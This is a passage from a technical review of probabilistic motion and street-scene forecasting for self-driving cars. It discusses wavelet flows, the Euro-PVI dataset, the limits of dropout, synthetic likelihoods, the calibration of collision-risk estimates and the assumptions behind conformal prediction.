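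The change reduced the error at the final time step from 0.94 to 0.57, and adding information about surrounding vehicles lowered it to 0.55. The paper also compares these figures with 1.09 and 1.04 for two rival models. That comparison is unfair because the rival models made a single forecast for each vehicle, while the group's figures are averages over the best 10% of its samples. The drop from 0.94 to 0.57 is better evidence because both figures use the same measure.

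### Coarse-to-fine prediction with Haar wavelets

A flow over z gives exact densities for the latent variable, but the likelihood of the path still has to be estimated. Bhattacharyya, Straehle and colleagues (2020), in *Haar Wavelet based Block Autoregressive Flows for Trajectories*, applied flows to the path itself, which makes its likelihood exact. The model first draws a coarse version of the path and then adds detail. Suppose a person's positions along a street are 2, 4, 7 and 9 m. Averaging neighbouring pairs gives 3 and 8, and averaging again gives 5.5. This last average and the differences between the first member of each pair and the pair's average (−1 and −1, then −2.5) are enough to rebuild the path exactly. The model draws the overall average first, then the differences from coarsest to finest. On Stanford Drone, its error at four seconds was 3.2 and its negative log-likelihood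 83.1, compared with 3.5 and 84.1 for both the 2019 model and a flow that computes exact likelihoods but lacks the coarse-to-fine structure. The improvement on this dataset therefore seems to come from that structure, although the paper also credits exact inference. On a dataset of German intersections, the error at five seconds was 1.74, compared with 1.99 for the simpler flow and 2.21 for the 2019 model.

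### Euro-PVI and a shared latent space

Drone recordings provide little information about how people react to the car making the forecast. To record these reactions for *Euro-PVI*, Bhattacharyya, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021) drove a car with cameras and a laser scanner through Brussels and Leuven for two weeks, returning to places such as railway stations at busy times. They defined an interaction as an event in which the car or another road user changes speed or direction because of the other. A co-driver tagged these events during the drive. The dataset has 1,077 scenes with 6,177 pedestrians and 1,581 cyclists, 2.2 hours in total. Most of these people came within about 8 m of the car, whereas most people in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset from North America and Asia, stayed more than about 20 m away.

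Earlier autoencoders drew the latent variable z for each road user independently, so they could predict a future in which a pedestrian steps out and a cyclist rides straight through the same spot. The Euro-PVI model draws these variables one after another, each depending on the earlier ones, so the cyclist's draw can take into account that the pedestrian steps out. An attention mechanism weights the other road users according to their positions and past movements.

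The group predicted positions three seconds ahead and measured the final error of the best of 20 samples. Their model's error was 0.51 m, compared with 0.54 m for Trajectron++, a leading model at the time. The negative log-likelihood improved from 0.15 to −0.05 (it can be negative because a probability density can exceed one). Without any interactions, the model's error was 0.56 m, and with interactions between people but not with the car, it was 0.53 m. On nuScenes, including the car made no difference to the error, which is consistent with the larger distances in that dataset.

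The models' errors differ by a few centimetres, and the choice of training data mattered more. When the group trained the same model on nuScenes and tested it on Euro-PVI, its error rose by 10 cm to 0.61 m, while the error of Trajectron++ rose by 9 cm. This supports the group's complaint that existing datasets contain too few close encounters, at least for cars that will drive in European city centres.

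### How current models generate several futures

Conditional variational autoencoders are no longer the leading approach. In the doctoral thesis *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Freie Universität Berlin), Yao (2026) counts them among the earlier methods and mentions posterior collapse as a weakness. Many recent predictors have no random latent variable and instead output a small set of paths, usually six, with a probability for each. According to Yao, these models typically do not represent the full distribution of futures and often predict the average or most likely path, which is the problem Best of Many was meant to solve.

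Two newer approaches generate futures by sampling. Autoregressive models work like language models. They sample each road user's next movement from a fixed list, add it to the path and repeat. Pajouheshgar and Lampert did something similar with pixels in 2018. Early mistakes can build up in this approach. Diffusion models are trained to remove noise added to recorded paths. To make a forecast, they start from pure noise and remove it over many steps, guided by the map and the observed past.

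Like the Saarbrücken models, diffusion models transform random numbers into different futures depending on what the car has observed. They train on a bound on the likelihood, as the autoencoders do, rather than on the exact likelihood used by the Haar model. Joint prediction has become more common. Yao's diffusion model generates the movements of all road users in a scene together, and newer benchmarks score whole scenes as well as individual paths.

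The standard benchmarks still use best-of-N scoring, taking the best of six forecasts. Yao warns that such distance-based scores can fail to show whether the predicted traffic is plausible. Some benchmarks therefore also count how often the predicted road users collide or leave the road.

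## Whether the predicted probabilities match what happens

In *Bayesian Prediction of Future Street Scenes Using Synthetic Likelihoods*, Bhattacharyya, Fritz and Schiele (2018) argued that autonomous and assisted driving need calibrated uncertainty because users have to know how much they can trust a prediction. They did not develop the argument further, but it can be developed by considering how a car decides what to do.

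A car has to act while a pedestrian's next move is still uncertain, so the best action depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, takes these probabilities from the forecast. If they are wrong, the planner will sometimes choose the wrong action even if the rest of the system works perfectly.

Suppose a collision counts as a loss of 1,000 and needless braking as a loss of 1. The expected loss from driving on is 1,000 times the probability of a collision, so the car should brake if that probability is above 0.001. If the forecast is 0.0005 but the true probability is 0.002, the car drives on, with an expected loss of 2, twice the loss from braking. Errors in very small probabilities matter most for the decision to brake, because the same fourfold error at higher probabilities, such as a forecast of 10% instead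 of 40%, would still lead the car to brake.

In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to test a planner that rejects paths whose predicted collision risk exceeds a fixed limit. When the predicted risk was 35%, collisions occurred in 24% of cases, so the predictions were too cautious. This result does not show how accurate the predictions are for risks near 0.1%. A predictor also cannot assign a risk to someone the sensors have missed, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a kiosk.

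There is also some evidence that better calibration prevents collisions. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, trained four pedestrian predictors with the usual likelihood loss and again with a loss that penalises differences between stated and observed frequencies. They then simulated a robot using each version's forecasts to cross four recorded crowds. In the 16 comparisons, the new loss led to fewer collisions in ten cases and more in five. The ten were also the cases in which calibration improved most. In one of them, the collision rate fell from 20% to 9% even though the average position error rose from 1.1 m to 3.3 m. But the robot also took twice as long to cross, so some of the improvement may come from greater caution.

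### Objections to the argument

A forecast can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about particular people. Suppose it gives every pedestrian a collision probability of 0.0008, but one in ten is looking at a phone and has a true probability of 0.0071, while the others have 0.0001. The true average is 0.0008, so the forecast is calibrated, but the car never brakes. For the people with phones, the expected loss from driving on is 7.1 units. The forecast is also uninformative, like a flat 7% forecast for the Bosch pedestrians. Calibration must therefore also hold within the groups that a car needs to tell apart.

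Calibration may not be strictly necessary either. If a forecast were always a quarter of the true probability, engineers could make the car brake at a forecast of 0.00025 instead of 0.001. A forecast that ranks situations correctly can be corrected in this way, but no correction can separate situations that the forecast doesn't distinguish. Engineers would still have to measure how the predicted probabilities relate to the observed frequencies.

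The decision in the braking example is also final, whereas a real car keeps revising its plan. Li and colleagues set a risk budget that corresponds to a collision frequency of about 20%, which is tolerable only because the planner checks the path again at every step. An error in a forecast for four seconds ahead is therefore less serious than one for the last second, when there is no time left to correct it. For pedestrians, their planner uses the predicted paths but also treats each walking pedestrian as certain to continue at the current velocity.

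Small probabilities are the hardest to check. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a collision, roughly twice the number of clips in the Cityscapes test set. Showing the same for pedestrians with a phone, who make up one in ten, would take about 30,000 encounters in total.

### Why dropout models miss separate outcomes

The street-scene paper, which the group presented at the ICLR conference in 2019, predicts the whole image instead of individual people. Software first labels every pixel in the past frames as road, car, person and so on. A network then uses these labels and the car's past and future motion to predict the probability of each label at each pixel in the next frame. It repeats this step to predict later frames.

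Bhattacharyya and colleagues illustrate the weakness of dropout with a simple dataset. For half of the inputs the outcome is always 0, and for the other half it is either +0.3 or −0.3. They trained a small network with dropout and drew ten random masks. All ten resulting networks also predicted roughly 0 for the second half, where the outcome is never 0.

The cause is the log-likelihood in the training objective, which requires every sampled network to fit every data point. If outcomes of +0.3 and −0.3 are equally common, a network that predicts +0.3 is off by 0.6 half the time, so its mean squared error is 0.18. A network that predicts 0 is always off by 0.3, so its mean squared error is 0.09. The networks therefore converge on 0, and the spread between them, which is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, disappears. If they also predict a variance, the best value is 0.09, so they model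 the two outcomes as noise around 0.

The authors call this a failure to capture model uncertainty, but under Kendall and Gal's definitions it could defensibly be called noise, as could the pedestrian's decision at the kerb. The more serious fault is that the predictive distribution is a single bell curve centred on a value that never occurs.

### A classifier in place of the likelihood

The group added a classifier that learns to distinguish real futures from generated ones, so that the sampled networks can differ. If the classifier gives a future probability D of being real, the ratio D/(1 − D) estimates how common that future is in reality compared with the model's predictions. The group calls this ratio a synthetic likelihood, and training raises its logarithm for the generated futures. A network that always predicts +0.3 or one that always predicts −0.3 now does well because both outcomes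 look real, while a network that predicts 0 does badly.

The classifier also discourages the networks from all predicting the same outcome, but only weakly. If they all predict +0.3, this outcome is twice as common among the predictions as in reality, so the ratio is 1/2 and the penalty, minus the logarithm of this ratio, is 0.69. In general, the penalty for never predicting an outcome with probability p is −log(1 − p). This is 0.36 for the pedestrian at the kerb with a 30% chance of stepping out, and only 0.002 for a collision with a probability of 0.002. With the ordinary log-likelihood, the penalty grows without limit as the predicted probability of something that does happen approaches zero.

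Switching from real futures to generated ones reverses the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric, and this is why omissions incur so little penalty. The paper's derivation wrongly treats the switch as an equivalent step.

That is a good reason to keep the log-likelihood in the objective as well. The group kept it for street scenes, with the same weight as the synthetic likelihood, but their stated reason was that it made training more stable. In the example with ±0.3, they used the classifier alone, and the networks covered both outcomes. In the street-scene model, the log-likelihood still favored predicting the average, so the benefit there should be smaller.

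### Results on street scenes

The table shows results on Cityscapes for predictions 0.6 seconds ahead. Overlap is the area where the predicted and true labels agree, as a percentage of the area covered by either, averaged over the classes. For the dropout models, overlap is averaged over the best 5% of 100 samples. "Weight dropout" is the group's variant, which switches off individual weights and uses the same mask everywhere in the image.

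| Model | Overlap with the true scene | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the last observed frame | 37.1 | 1.35 |
| Deterministic network | 46.6 | 0.89 |
| Standard dropout | 46.1 | 0.80 |
| Weight dropout | 46.6 | 0.79 |
| Weight dropout with synthetic likelihoods | 47.1 | 0.79 |

Even the best samples from standard dropout have a lower overlap than the deterministic network's single prediction, and the full method is only half a point ahead. A conditional variational autoencoder reached 46.8.

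The gain in likelihood is clearer. A drop from 0.89 to 0.79 means the model assigns about 10% more probability to the true label, on geometric average. However, weight dropout achieves the same drop without the classifier, so synthetic likelihoods made no measurable difference to the probabilities at 0.6 seconds.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues then tested calibration directly with a reliability diagram, which groups predictions by their stated probability and plots how often those in each group come true. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. All the Bayesian versions were closer to the diagonal than the deterministic network and the autoencoder, but the researchers did not quantify the remaining gap.

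The test checks the probabilities given to pixel classes, and in most street images, road, buildings and sky take up far more pixels than people do. Probabilities for pedestrians could therefore be quite wrong without moving the overall curve much. The diagram also uses the average of all sampled predictions. If a cyclist is equally likely to go left or right, a model whose samples each show a faint cyclist on both sides has the same average as one whose samples each show a definite cyclist on one side or the other, so the diagram cannot show whether the classifier solved the problem it was meant to solve.

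### No such test for people's paths

In the thesis, Bhattacharyya also describes the on-board model's uncertainty about pedestrians' paths as calibrated. The evidence given is that the uncertainty rises with the error, and the empirical error bound, but neither is a comparison of stated probabilities with observed frequencies. A direct test would be to draw regions around the forecasts that should contain, say, 50%, 80% and 95% of the true positions, and measure the percentage each one actually contains.

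In the ICLR paper, the group objected to conditional variational autoencoders partly because nobody had shown that their uncertainty was calibrated. The group's own trajectory models from 2019 and 2021 were nevertheless of this type, and the group evaluated them with best-of-N errors and likelihoods. Better calibration improves likelihood, but more accurate position predictions can too, so a better likelihood does not prove that the probabilities are right.

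Bhattacharyya is more cautious in the thesis's outlook, writing that the street-scene results are "still far from being perfectly calibrated" and that training a classifier alongside the model is computationally demanding and unstable. As an alternative, Bhattacharyya recommends ensembles, sets of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty.

### Recent measurements on trajectories

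Tests of calibration are still uncommon. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that researchers have paid far less attention to calibration than to estimating uncertainty.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested this directly on pedestrian predictors that observe 3.2 seconds of movement and predict the next 4.8. Each forecast is a two-dimensional bell curve, so ellipses of one, two and three standard deviations should contain 39%, 86% and 99% of the true positions. For the Social LSTM, this time with pooling, the smallest ellipse contained 54% and the largest only 89%. The forecast was too wide in the middle and too narrow at the edges, and people ended up outside the largest ellipse about ten times as often as predicted. Stretching or shrinking the bell curve cannot correct both errors, and the error at the edges matters more for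 a car that has to react to small probabilities.

They also tested the most recent of their predictors in unfamiliar places. When they trained and tested it on different parts of the same recordings, stated and observed coverage differed by 10.9 percentage points on average. The gap was 19.6 points on a scene it had not seen in training. The new loss reduced these figures to 5.6 and 15.2, so the predictor was still less well calibrated in a new scene with the new loss than in a familiar one without it. In the Saarbrücken group's own transfer from nuScenes to Euro-PVI, position errors rose, but the group did not check what happened to the probabilities.

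### Conformal prediction and what it assumes

Conformal prediction corrects a forecast after training by producing a region that contains the true position with at least a chosen probability. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, includes a compact version of the method. Suppose a predictor has made 99 forecasts and the errors are known. For 90% coverage, the 90th smallest error becomes the radius of a circle around each new forecast. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the circle has at least a 90% chance of containing the true position. This works for any predictor, although a poor one needs larger circles.

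The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, they should come from the same conditions. Guaranteeing a low miss rate also takes many calibration cases. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 for one time step, and almost 12,000 for 12 steps together if the risk is divided equally among them. Moments from the same drive resemble one another, so *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) treats a whole drive as one case.

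For motorway traffic, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares dropout with an ensemble. Both missed the 95% coverage target until a conformal correction brought them close to it. This suggests that the ensembles recommended in Bhattacharyya's thesis would not have solved the problem alone.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all trajectories, not for each scene, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out. If 90% of pedestrians walk straight on and 10% turn, a region could contain 95% of the first group and 45% of the second and still reach 90% overall. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that an exact guarantee for every situation is generally impossible without assumptions about the data. A guarantee for a limited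 set of groups is possible, but requiring one for arbitrary groups can make the regions very large. The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets that might have been collected, so the one actually used may give lower coverage.

*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports average coverage of 90.9%, against a target of 90%, in pedestrian scenes that the model had not seen in training. However, the correction used half of the test data from each new scene, which a car arriving there for the first time would not have. In another test, regions calibrated on slow nuScenes traffic contained 99.8% of fast vehicles, whose paths are easier to predict. Those regions were safe but larger than necessary, and the same reasoning implies that regions calibrated on fast traffic would be too small for slow traffic.

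Several methods deal with changing conditions. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, calibrate separately for settings such as junctions and roundabouts. They measure the error from the closest of several predicted paths, so the stated coverage does not apply to the interval around any single path. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, describe two other approaches. Robust methods enlarge the regions to allow for a change in conditions, but they require an assumption in advance about how large the change can be. Adaptive methods adjust the regions during the drive, but they guarantee coverage only as an average over time. The paper's own method generates artificial calibration data to match conditions the car can observe, such as traffic density, and has so far been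 tested in simulation.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that a correction after training does not improve the predictor itself. For example, if the forecast for the pedestrian at the kerb is a single point at the kerb, a circle with 90% coverage for people in this situation needs a radius of about 2.1 m. The coverage is correct, but most of the circle is road where the pedestrian will almost certainly not be. The circle also gives no probability for the spot the car is about to drive through, which the planner needs to decide whether to brake.
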